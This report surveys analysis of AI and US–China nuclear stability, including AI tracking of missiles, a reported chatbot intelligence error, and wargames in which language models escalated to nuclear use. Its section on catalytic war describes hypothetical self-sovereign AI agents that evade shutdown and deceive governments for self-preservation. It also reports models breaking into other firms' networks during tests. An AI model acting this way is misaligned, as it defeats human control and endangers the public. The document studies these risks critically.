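# Ankit Panda on AI, Escalation Risk and US–China Strategic Stability

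## Panda's work and the US–China nuclear balance

Ankit Panda works on nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, as a Stanton Senior Fellow in its Nuclear Policy Program. Panda is also a research affiliate at MIT's Center for Nuclear Security Policy and has written two books, *Kim Jong Un and the Bomb* (2020) and *The New Nuclear Age* (2025). Shorter work appears in Nukesletter, a Substack newsletter, and on *Thinking the Unthinkable*, a podcast from War on the Rocks. Panda's work mainly covers nuclear strategy, escalation, the protection of allies and nonproliferation.

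In 2026 a growing share of this output concerned artificial intelligence. In August Schwartz, Horowitz and Panda (2026) discussed whether automating launch decisions could make nuclear threats more credible, in *Automating Nuclear Threats in the Age of AI*. Early in September Nukesletter carried an issue on AI and catalytic nuclear war, a war between two nuclear-armed states that a third party deliberately brings about. Later that month *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda 2026), written with a co-author, drew on the history of nuclear verification for ways to check limits on AI. In October LaRoche and Panda (2026) argued in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks for it. In *One Nuclear Policy Thinker’s Approach to AI Use*, Panda (2026) dates a change in personal working habits to November 2025, when Anthropic released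 its model Opus 4.5. By December 2026 Panda was using an old laptop, left running around the clock, to coordinate about 40 AI research agents, though Panda does not use AI to write.

Most of Panda's writing on AI concerns nuclear-armed states in general. Among China's forces, Panda has paid particular attention to the navy. Reletter's *Nukesletter* listing includes a March 2026 issue titled *A Glimpse at China's Naval Nuclear Future*. In July, *Reading China's Pacific Missile Test* (Alberque and Panda, 2026) discussed a Chinese submarine's missile launch and why risk reduction with Beijing has moved so slowly.

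### Second strikes and stability

Deterrence between nuclear rivals rests on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack. When both sides have it, neither can escape destruction by firing first, a condition analysts call mutual vulnerability. Strategic stability means that nuclear rivals have little incentive to strike first in a crisis or to race to build more weapons. War is still possible in a stable relationship, but Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, adds that it should start only deliberately, because at least one side sees no other way to protect its core interests. Michael Horowitz is a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who worked on emerging military technology at the US Defense Department from 2022 to 2024.

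Counterforce attacks, which target an opponent's nuclear forces rather than its cities, could prevent a second strike by destroying the weapons needed for it. An attack on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) could have the same effect while leaving the weapons intact. NC3 is the people, sensors, networks and procedures through which leaders learn of attacks and direct nuclear forces. A state that fears such attacks may turn to launch on warning, which means launching nuclear weapons on evidence of an incoming attack, before it lands. This keeps the missiles from being destroyed before they can be used, but a false alarm could start a nuclear war.

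### The balance in late 2026

China long relied on a small nuclear arsenal. Mao Zedong wanted the bomb as protection against nuclear blackmail, and his successors held that a "lean and effective" force was enough, according to the Center for Global Security Research's *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026). Admiral Liu Huaqing, who built up the modern Chinese navy, once estimated that a large nuclear first strike would leave China with less than a tenth of its land-based missiles, and he looked to submarines to make up the difference. In 2011, other Chinese naval experts still estimated that 5 to 10 percent of land-based and airborne weapons would survive, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2018). A later Carnegie Endowment study (2024), not by Panda, describes the aim of these decades of effort as a credible second strike that would secure mutual vulnerability with the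 United States.

In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate that China now has about 620 warheads and the fastest-growing arsenal of the nine nuclear-armed states. China has dug about 350 new missile silos, 320 of them in three desert fields in the north. It has 475 launchers for missiles that can reach the continental United States, though many of the silos may still be empty. The Pentagon believes that China has loaded more than 100 of the new silos. Satellite images have not shown loading on that scale, but Kristensen and colleagues can reproduce the Pentagon's warhead count only by assigning up to 160 warheads to those silos. Nearly all Chinese warheads are probably stored separately from their launchers.

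The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. It also used to project about 1,500 by 2035, but its recent reports omit that figure. Even 1,500 would be less than half of the current US stockpile, which is why Kristensen and colleagues reject official talk of China as a coming nuclear "peer". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* that the United States and Russia each have around 1,800 deployed warheads.

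China has six ballistic missile submarines with 12 launch tubes each. On July 6, 2026, one of them fired a missile more than 7,200 kilometres into the Pacific. Kristensen and colleagues think it was a JL-2, an older type that cannot reach the continental United States from waters near China. The Pentagon estimates that China has replaced all its deployed JL-2s with the longer-range JL-3. According to RUSI's *The Maritime Leg of China’s Naval Deterrent is Coming of Age*, the JL-3 could hit the continental United States from protected waters near China. A submarine that can stay in those waters is harder for an enemy to follow.

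New START, the last treaty capping US and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. China was never a party to it, but its build-up helped to end it. Perry World House, the research institute that Horowitz directs, counts American worry about China among the main obstacles to an extension, along with Russia's war in Ukraine. In January 2025, President Donald Trump announced a large expansion of air and missile defences called Golden Dome. Missile defences could weaken China's second strike, because a system that a full Chinese salvo would overwhelm might still stop the few missiles left after a US first strike. Kristensen and colleagues write that the existing US system is not meant for use against Chinese missiles, but they list overcoming missile defences among China's probable reasons for building the silos.

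China's policy is never to use nuclear weapons first, and its forces keep what Beijing calls a "moderate" level of alert. The Pentagon thinks China is moving to launch on warning, citing its silos, which suit quick-firing solid-fuel missiles, its roughly five early-warning satellites, and its exercises. In a November 2021 drill, a launch battalion was told that an enemy missile would "kill" it in five minutes. The standard procedure was to evacuate, but the commander ordered the troops to fire on the spot. It is unclear from the account of the drill whether the battalion's role was nuclear or conventional. Kristensen and colleagues consider it just as likely that China wants to be able to disperse and fire quickly in a crisis, without adopting a launch-on-warning policy.

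### How better tracking could weaken a second strike

A truck-mounted missile survives by moving and a submarine by staying hidden. Finding either requires picking out faint signals in large amounts of sensor data, a task well suited to machine learning. On land, drones would watch the areas where launchers operate, and software would identify the vehicles, combine sightings from different sensors and follow each launcher as it moved. The network would then send a launcher's position to a weapon, which would have to arrive before the launcher had gone far. At sea, sensors in narrow passages could detect submarines going through, and pattern recognition could show crews where to search. Horowitz cites Task Force Ocean, a US Navy research effort that set out to train algorithms to outperform people at such tracking.

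Horowitz also gives reasons to think that a disarming strike would remain very hard. An attacker must track all the launchers at once across a large country while their crews try to hide them. The launchers keep moving while the attacker sends the coordinates and the weapon is in flight. Underwater drones are small and have little power, and radio signals travel poorly through seawater. Even tracking Chinese submarines, which have to pass through known chokepoints, would take so many sensors that it would require advances in batteries and miniature electronics as well as in AI.

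The number of mobile launchers that survive an attack depends heavily on how many the attacker finds. In a hypothetical case, a state has 100 launchers, and an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each one it finds. If the attacker finds 50, it destroys 45 on average and 55 survive. If it finds 90, 19 survive, and if it finds 99, about 11 survive. Finding 99 instead of 90 destroys only about eight more, because one in ten of the launchers found survives however good the search is. To reduce the number of survivors further, the attacker has to destroy a larger share of the launchers it finds, for instance by firing twice at each. Two independent shots would destroy 99% of the launchers found, so about two would survive if the attacker found 99.

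Real shots are unlikely to be independent. If the first weapon misses because the launcher has moved, or because the software mistook a decoy for a launcher, a second weapon aimed at the same spot also misses, and the number of survivors stays near 11. Search errors can be correlated too. A tracking network might find every launcher nine times out of ten and none the tenth time, perhaps because the defender has jammed a data link. On average it still finds 90% of launchers and 19 survive, but the attacker now faces ten survivors in nine cases out of ten and all 100 in the tenth. A leader who might accept about 19 survivors could well refuse a one-in-ten chance of 100. Correlated failures can also hurt the defender, since a stolen patrol schedule would expose many launchers at once.

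The defender has to guess at all these numbers because it cannot inspect the other side's algorithms, and a cautious planner will assume that they work. It could build more launchers. With 300 instead of 100, a search that finds 90% leaves 57 survivors. The rival then has more targets to cover and may want more weapons of its own, which would start an arms race. The defender could also shorten the time between warning and launch. Horowitz expects fear of AI-accelerated conventional war to push states towards launch on warning, or towards authorizing commanders in advance to fire. The most dangerous response would be to fire first in a crisis, which a government might do if it expected to lose its missiles.

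Two features of China's nuclear posture increase that last risk. Despite China's pledge of no first use, its officials have in the past said privately that it reserves the right to use nuclear weapons if conventional weapons strike its nuclear forces, according to Kristensen and colleagues. China also has about 300 launchers for the DF-26, a missile that can carry a conventional or nuclear warhead, and perhaps 100 nuclear warheads for them. If the United States searched for conventional DF-26s during a war over Taiwan, it would therefore find nuclear ones too, and Beijing might not be able to tell which ones the United States was looking for.

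Work on China's silo fields was under way by March 2020, and Kristensen and colleagues attribute it to several factors, including prestige and the modernization of the Russian, Indian and US arsenals. The build-up is therefore not a response to AI. Kristensen and colleagues also argue that because China's launchers are in tunnels across vast mountain areas, even a large nuclear power could not disarm the country fully enough to prevent some retaliation.

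### What Chinese military researchers fear

Chinese specialists are less sure. In November 2026 Chris Buckley of *The New York Times* reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies and found military researchers worried that AI could help US forces detect, track and strike China's missiles faster. According to Stanciuc's account of the review, two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that the United States could cut the time it takes to make nuclear decisions "from the traditional 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less". Gerald C. Brown, a former State Department analyst, told the newspaper that Beijing expects AI to make it much harder for its missiles to survive. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said that the American lead in advanced chips adds to the concern.

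The review is good evidence of what Chinese military researchers believe, which is what matters for the argument about doubt, but much weaker evidence of American capabilities. The 90-second figure is two outsiders' estimate of what the United States could do, and a faster decision in Washington would not by itself locate any launchers. Research papers also do not show what Xi Jinping and the Central Military Commission, which controls China's nuclear weapons, have concluded. Under the commission, China has dispersed its forces and is testing AI that would help its missiles evade defences. These actions are consistent with the fear, but also with older worries about American missile defence and precision weapons.

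### Horowitz on trust and experience

Horowitz argues that AI's effect on strategic stability will change over time, because people's trust in a technology and its performance change at different speeds. At first, users expect too much and fall into automation bias, letting a machine make judgments they could make better themselves. In experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, people monitoring a system with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people without one. They missed events the aid failed to flag, and they followed its bad advice even when other, fully reliable indicators contradicted it. Horowitz considers this early period the most dangerous for stability. A military might trust an algorithm with early warning, or take risks in a crisis because it overrates its surveillance.

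Trust in a new technology can fall too far after disappointments. Horowitz compares this "trust gap" to the American Civil War, when Union generals kept muzzle-loading rifles although breech-loaders and repeaters were already mature. In the nuclear case, an overcautious military might forgo software that would have exposed a false alarm. With more experience, expectations come to match performance, which Horowitz calls calibration. This is a conceptual model, and Horowitz concedes that there is hardly any evidence yet on AI in nuclear forces. Some technologies, such as DVD players, never went through a hype cycle, and an early accident can set adoption back.

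The scheme fits early warning better than it fits the hunt for missiles. Calibration depends on feedback, and although a military can practise tracking a rival's launchers every day in peacetime, it cannot rehearse the disarming strike or see how the rival would hide in a war. Accurate beliefs would also fail to reassure the targeted state if the tracking worked, because it would be right to doubt its second strike. Horowitz allows that some uses of AI, if carried as far as strategists imagine, would probably undermine some countries' second strikes, and that the risk grows if AI and related technologies advance faster than most experts assume.

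For Horowitz, the most important factor is how secure a state feels before it adopts AI. The more confident it is in its second strike, the less reason it has to accept fast but unreliable automation in its nuclear forces. Horowitz expects the temptation to be strongest in states that feel highly vulnerable, such as North Korea or even Pakistan, and suggests that autocratic leaders may like algorithms because they reduce the number of officers who could disobey an order. By this argument, the fears in the Chinese studies would make risky automation more attractive to China, while its several hundred new silos and longer-range submarine missiles should make it less so. Horowitz notes that larger arsenals could reduce the need for dangerous uses of AI, and Kristensen and colleagues also think a bigger force might leave China's leaders less worried about survival and less likely to overreact.

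## How military AI could turn a crisis into nuclear escalation

Doubts about whether a country could retaliate after a nuclear attack build up over years, as sensors improve and arsenals grow. AI could also push two nuclear powers towards war within days, even if neither could destroy the other's missiles. Chinese experts also think AI could intensify escalation and lead to nuclear use, according to SIPRI (2026), a peace research institute in Stockholm. Panda's recent writing concentrates on AI agents, which could set two states against each other or take over the repair of nuclear command networks. Both ideas are still hypothetical, and there is more evidence for two simpler dangers, false intelligence and bad advice.

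### False intelligence

In the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that falsely stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The error came from an AI chatbot. Lillis and Cohen (2026) disclosed the episode on CNN on September 18 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four people familiar with it.

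*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarizes how the error spread. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. Commanders treated it like any other report because it looked like one. Military aircraft took off, and armed personnel prepared to board the ship.

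Shortly before the planned boarding, officials re-examined the intelligence behind the report, found that the analyst had relied on an AI chatbot that got the cargo wrong, and called off the operation. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. One of its sources called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* cites other sources' warnings that similar errors had happened before and that the US military has no common rules for catching them. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN. US Central Command, which is responsible for the Middle East, did not immediately comment either, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The account therefore rests on anonymous sources.

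A false report leads to nuclear war only if several other things go wrong. Leaders have to act on it before anyone checks it, the rival has to respond with force, and both governments then have to fail to stop the fighting. The ship case came close to meeting the first condition but provides no evidence about the others. Biddle (2026) writes in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the incident could have led to human extinction, but this claim skips most of these steps. Boarding a merchant ship would have been a serious provocation, but China could have responded with a protest or by detaining an American ship. Biddle makes a stronger point in noting that the error happened under direct human supervision. The analyst chose the question, read the answer and passed it on, so human involvement gave no protection until somebody checked the evidence.

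The main objection is that intelligence failures also happen without AI. In late February 2026 a missile hit a school in Iran and killed an estimated 120 children. The US military was using AI on a large scale to select targets in that war. Yet according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, investigators found that the case centred on two ordinary failures. Someone had missed an analyst's note, and computer systems did not share information. Better software might have caught the mistake.

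AI can still make errors of this kind harder to notice. A human analyst's weak report often has visible flaws, such as vague wording or missing sources, while a chatbot can write up a guess as fluently as a fact. Officials could recheck the intelligence on a ship that would take days to reach port, but a leader considering launch on warning would have only minutes. However, early warning of a missile attack comes from dedicated satellites and radars, and operators can check one against the other. The ship case is therefore better evidence about how AI could start a conventional clash than about how it could directly cause a nuclear launch.

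### Bad advice

AI could also do harm when its information is accurate, by recommending escalation. This would matter if its advice was more aggressive than that of human advisers and if leaders or their staffs followed it. There is some evidence that people defer to AI. Defense One (2026) describes research at the Wharton School which found that people relied on a language model's judgment even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". A Princeton study found that chatbots gave users false confidence by flattering them. Flattery might reinforce a leader's caution as easily as their aggression.

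In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne, of King's College London, tested how aggressive the models themselves are. Payne had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The fictional countries loosely resembled the Cold War rivals. One had better technology, and the other had stronger conventional forces and a risk-taking leader.

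On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. It then announced a move and secretly chose its actual move, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time. They had 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war, described in words without a numerical ranking. Occasionally, the program replaced a chosen move with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident or an unauthorized action. Only the side whose move was replaced knew it was an accident.

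In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. In 16, at least one side went as far as threatening strategic nuclear strikes, or further. The models differed in how often they reached each level:

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Strategic nuclear threat or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
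| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser move (a final nuclear warning in one case, an expanded campaign of nuclear strikes in the other), and the accident rule replaced it with all-out war. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions on the list, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender.

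GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. Against the other models, it lost all four games without a deadline, usually because it held back while its opponent escalated, but won six of the eight with one. Its median peak on Payne's 1,000-point escalation scale rose from 175 (nuclear posturing) to 900 (beyond a threat of strategic strikes). Payne suggests that training on human feedback had given the model a high threshold for escalation, which the prospect of certain defeat overcame. If so, a military that tested such a model only in open-ended scenarios would think it safer than it is. However, Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios could explain part of the change.

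Panda and Andrew Reddie raised doubts in April 2026 about what such games show, and Payne's design is another reason for caution. The games had winners and losers, and some prompts told a model that its opportunity might not come again. A model that escalated under those instructions may have been playing the role it was given. No people played the same games, so the results cannot show whether the models were more aggressive than human players would have been. The samples were also small, and GPT-5.2's rise from no wins to 75% is based on 12 games. Newer models have since replaced all three that were tested.

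Payne cites an earlier experiment, from 2024, in which Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and national security experts the same US–China crisis. The models were significantly more aggressive, but their choices also depended heavily on how the scenario was framed.

The main limit of these games as evidence about bad advice is that Payne's models acted as commanders rather than advisers. Payne writes that no one proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. An official would more likely ask a model to list options or criticize a plan, and might get a much more careful answer. A better test would give the same crisis to models and experienced officials, ask both for advice without telling them to win, and measure how much the advice changed what decision-makers did. Until someone runs that test, Payne's tournament is a poor basis for predicting what models would tell a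 president, though it is a good reason to test them under time pressure.

### Catalytic nuclear war

In the classic case of catalytic nuclear war, A and B are nuclear-armed rivals and C is a third party that would gain from a conflict between them. C might carry out an attack that A blames on B, or it might provoke B and then call on A for protection. Most writers on the subject assume that C is a smaller nuclear power, an ally of a nuclear power or a terrorist group. C may want only a crisis rather than a war, for example to draw a powerful ally into a local dispute.

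In *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War*, Panda (2026) argues that C could be an AI system. Panda starts from the fact that AI agents already pursue their goals in surprising and undesirable ways. In 2026, for instance, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had unexpectedly broken into other companies' networks during internal tests, as Biddle reports. Panda then supposes that an agent could earn enough to pay for its own computing. Such an agent, which researchers call "self-sovereign" AI, would be much harder to shut down than a model that runs only in a known data centre.

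Such a system could affect governments by deceiving them or getting people to act for it, without touching nuclear weapons or NC3. Panda therefore distinguishes this problem from a loss of control inside a nuclear force, such as an automated retaliation system that fires by mistake.

In a classic catalytic war, C acts because it expects to gain something. An AI system in C's role might find a crisis useful without wanting a nuclear war, and Panda thinks that reasonably well-aligned agents should not want one. In one of his examples, A and B are competing to regulate advanced AI and computing power, and their efforts threaten infrastructure that the system depends on. A crisis between them could help the system keep running. This fits the traditional definition of catalytic war, with self-preservation as the motive.

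A system could also cause a crisis without any such plan. Panda suggests that more ordinary goals, such as acquiring computing power or competing with other AI systems, could lead to strange and harmful results. If something the system did for money looked to A like an attack by B, A might retaliate. Nobody would have intended the conflict, so strictly speaking it would be an accident with an outside cause. Panda's definition is loose enough to include this case, because it requires only that the third party act deliberately.

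A and B can threaten or bargain with a C that wants something, but threats are useless against an AI system that does not foresee what it will cause. Such a system would also be harder to identify as the cause, because investigators often ask who benefits from an attack, and if no outsider does, they suspect the rival. Panda warns that even if A discovered the system during a crisis, A might believe that B was controlling it.

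Several things count against the scenario. Panda says only that a plausible case of self-sovereign AI is probably getting closer. A system that needs data centres, electricity and new chips would also have a strong reason to avoid nuclear war, although it could still cause a smaller crisis that escalated. Governments could use their own AI to expose a deception, and Panda concedes that one of the scenarios assumes they do not. A and B would also probably have to be close to war already, and many other events could then start one. Panda describes a way a war could start, but there is no evidence yet about how likely it is.

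The idea is easy to apply to the United States and China, because they lead the world in AI and, in a crisis over Taiwan, each would readily suspect the other of being behind an unexplained attack. The incident with the Chinese ship also suggests that a little deception might be enough to cause trouble, since an honest mistake was enough to get American aircraft into the air.

### Self-healing NC3

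In *‘Self-Healing’ Nuclear Command and Control Systems and AI Agents*, Panda (2026) considers whether AI could repair a state's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) during a nuclear war. Strategists have generally assumed that NC3 can only get worse once such a war begins, as attacks destroy sensors and cut communications, and leaders gradually lose contact with their forces. No self-repairing system exists, but Panda imagines a network maintained by persistent agentic AI, his term for agents that act for long periods with little human supervision. The agents would assess the damage, find a way to reconnect what was left and make the changes themselves. An "overseer" might direct thousands of other agents, each responsible for part of the network. Leaders could then send orders to their forces, or negotiate an end to the war, even after nuclear weapons had been used.

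A leader who expects to lose communications and control soon after an attack has a reason to launch on warning or to authorize commanders in advance to fire. The argument for a network that can repair itself is that leaders who trusted it could wait until they knew whether an attack was real.

The same fear discourages leaders from using nuclear weapons in the first place. A limited nuclear strike might seem to serve a leader's interests in a desperate conventional war, but Panda argues that leaders have considered it too great a gamble because it could lead to all-out war if control broke down. More confidence in NC3 could make such a strike look less risky.

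For example, if a leader valued the gain from a limited strike at 1 and the loss from all-out war at 20, the strike would look worthwhile only if the chance of all-out war were below 5%. If self-healing NC3 lowered the leader's estimate of that chance from 40% to 20%, the strike would still not look worthwhile. If it lowered the estimate to 3%, the leader would have a reason to strike. Moderate confidence in the network could therefore reduce the pressure to launch early without making a limited strike attractive, but very high confidence could reduce that pressure and also make the strike attractive.

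All of this assumes that the network works, or at least that leaders believe it does. Panda also argues that the agents would add a layer that rivals can attack and operators cannot check. To repair a network, agents need access to many parts of it, and a rival who corrupted them might gain the same access. The agents would also create new connections during a war, when operators would have little time to check whether a change was sound. Nobody could test the system beforehand under the conditions of a real nuclear war. If agents rerouted nuclear orders through networks that also serve conventional forces, a rival that attacked those networks for conventional reasons could damage NC3 without knowing it.

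The worst outcome would be for leaders to trust a network that then failed. They might order a limited strike because they expected to stay in control, and then lose it. It would be safer if the network worked but leaders did not trust it, though the network would then do little to stop them from launching early.

Panda concludes that self-healing NC3 is a "bad idea" and, on balance, highly risky. Panda wrote about it because governments might still find it tempting, since keeping NC3 working under attack is an old, unsolved problem. In the near term, Panda is most concerned that a rival of the United States will deploy untested agents, and wants Washington to discourage this. Panda also gives the best reason to doubt that it will happen, which is that organizations that run nuclear weapons tend to be conservative about new technology.

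China could have reasons both to want such a network and to avoid it. If Beijing is moving towards launch on warning, as the Pentagon believes, confidence that its orders would still get through after an attack could make it more willing to wait before launching. But China would be relying on AI agents in a war against a country with better chips, and Chinese leaders might fear that the United States had tampered with the agents. Washington could not easily tell whether the network had made China's leaders more patient or more willing to risk a limited strike.

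## Human-control pledges, dialogue and crisis communication

At a summit in Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is the most specific position on AI and nuclear weapons that the two governments share. It rules out a machine that launches missiles by itself, but it does not cover false warnings, conventional strikes on nuclear forces or self-repairing command networks. For those dangers, the two countries have to rely on talks that China has suspended before and crisis lines that it has not always answered.

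### From the 2022 positions to Lima

In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, a US advisory body led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, recommended restricting AI's role in decisions to use nuclear weapons. Chris McGuire, who worked for the commission and then the White House, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that Defense Department officials found the idea "weird" when he raised it that year, and that they let it into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review partly because they had more important issues to debate.

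In the review, the United States promised that a person would take part in every step "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Britain and France adopted versions of the commitment the same year. Washington then spent about two years seeking a similar commitment from Beijing, according to Pranay Vaddi, who was senior director for arms control on Biden's National Security Council. Xi accepted a much simpler sentence that left out the words about informing and executing decisions.

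Vaddi considers getting the same sentence into both governments' readouts (their separate summaries of a meeting) a success by the standards of US–China arms control. But he told ChinaTalk, "I wouldn't call it an agreement", and he thinks the readouts show only a shared intent. Neither government signed anything, defined human control or promised to show the other how its forces work. Vaddi says the statement would mean more only if each side understood how the other is bringing AI into its military, which both keep secret. McGuire still values the statement because China rarely commits itself to anything on nuclear policy.

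American law, which does not bind China, now goes further than the Lima text. In the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025, Congress called for a human in the loop in nuclear decisions. Vaddi notes that Congress has also referred to "positive human actions" in carrying out those decisions, which could mean that a theatre commander as well as the president would have to approve a launch.

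### Four cases

A plain reading of the American and Lima texts gives different answers for four uses of AI:

| Case | US policy of 2022 | Lima statement of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| An AI orders a nuclear launch | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| An AI writes the warning assessment a president relies on | A human must take part | Not covered |
| An AI-aided conventional strike hits nuclear forces | Not covered | Not covered |
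| An AI agent reroutes NC3 | A human must take part if the change is critical to carrying out a launch order | Not covered |

Even for an AI that orders a launch, the Lima statement's limits are unclear. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand, or Perimeter. If its sensors detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and it could not reach the leadership, it would pass launch authority to an officer in a bunker. A modern copy might comply with the statement, because a person would still make the final choice. It is also unclear whether the statement applies after the first nuclear strike. McGuire wants a human to make the first decision to use nuclear weapons, but expects AI to make many decisions after that, perhaps including some about further launches.

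Human-control pledges are harder to apply to warning assessment. Suppose software combines satellite and radar data and reports 40 incoming missiles. An officer forwards the report, and the president has ten minutes to respond. The president controls the decision, so the United States has kept to the Lima statement even if the missiles do not exist. It may also have kept to its own stricter policy because an officer took part, even though the officer had no time to check the software's work. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI in these supporting roles could give leaders false confidence in their information. McGuire and Vaddi also see benefits, because better detection might give a president more time. McGuire calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" "profoundly wrong".

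Neither text covers conventional strikes, because the weapons are not nuclear. Vaddi gives the example of a mobile missile launcher hidden in a forest. If American intelligence on its position is out of date, the United States might need two or three nuclear weapons to be sure of destroying it. A conventional weapon already circling nearby could destroy it faster, and Vaddi suggests the United States might then need fewer nuclear weapons. China would still see this as a counterforce attack, and Chinese officials have said privately that such an attack could justify a nuclear response.

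An agent that reroutes NC3 communications changes how an order travels, but the leader still decides whether to give it. The Lima statement therefore permits the self-healing networks that Panda considers a bad idea. Even if the agent sent a launch order through the wrong network, or a rival corrupted the agent so that an order to stop never arrived, a human would still have made the decision to use nuclear weapons.

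### Did the promise cost anything?

P. W. Singer, a political scientist who writes about the future of war, thinks the promise was easy to make because neither leader would have considered breaking it. In AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), Singer argues that political leaders trust their own judgment too much to hand over the most important decision of their lives. Authoritarian leaders are even less likely to do so. In China, only Xi, as chairman of the Central Military Commission, can order a nuclear launch. Singer also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. A military might not advertise such a project, but the lack of any such request fits Beijing's general preference for central control.

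In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz (2026) give a reason why a government might automate launches anyway. A threat to launch a nuclear attack on a country that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. A leader could make the threat more believable by switching on a computer programmed to launch regardless of the consequences. This gives up the option of backing down, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window. Dead Hand was meant to guarantee retaliation, but Schwartz and Horowitz worry that a state could use automation to support aggression.

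*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) reports survey experiments with British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public that tested whether automation makes nuclear threats more credible or effective. Respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia and was warning NATO countries not to help. The threat was either ambiguous, explicitly nuclear and to be carried out by humans, or explicitly nuclear and to be carried out by an automated system. Respondents found both explicit threats more credible than the ambiguous one and were more willing to give in to them. All three samples gave some evidence that automation made an explicit threat more credible or more effective, but the results were inconsistent.

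In the experiment, automated threats also had a drawback for the state making them. Compared with ambiguous threats, they made the public more supportive of military spending and less supportive of nuclear disarmament. The public, but not the politicians, also thought that automation made accidental nuclear use more likely.

Survey respondents can be told that a system is automatic, but in a real crisis a government would have to convince its rival that the system was on and that nobody could switch it off at the last moment. The scenario also fits Russia better than China, which promises never to use nuclear weapons first and would gain little from automating a threat to do so. China would more likely be tempted by a system like Dead Hand, to guarantee retaliation if an American strike killed its leaders. Xi therefore probably gave up little by pledging human control in 2024, but the pledge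 could matter more if China's leaders came to doubt that they would survive a first strike.

### Official talks

American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology sector, and the meeting produced no joint statement. That July, China suspended its arms control consultations with the United States to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. The two governments had held only one round under Biden, in November 2023. When Biden and Xi made the human-control statement four months after the suspension, officials had no active arms control forum for working out what it meant.

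Donald Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. After their summit in Beijing in May, both governments said they wanted a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". The Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* explains that the phrase came from China and covered politics and economics as much as the military balance. It is therefore much broader than nuclear strategic stability.

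At their September summit in Washington, the United States and China set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. In the statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for the technology, while China's State Council called it an AI dialogue. The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

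The incident channel could help with the kind of crisis Panda describes in his work on catalytic war, in which an AI system's actions look like an attack by a rival. If an agent running on Chinese servers broke into an American military network, Beijing could warn Washington that it had not ordered the intrusion. But the warning would help only if American officials believed it, and a government that had ordered an attack would say the same thing. The channel would be more useful if both sides had already used it to report embarrassing incidents truthfully. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. But in mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would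 happen after an alert.

After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The understanding is wider than the Lima statement because it includes conventional operations, such as a strike on Chinese missile launchers. It is also looser, because a commander who approved an operation once and then let autonomous weapons choose the targets would arguably have been "involved". Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

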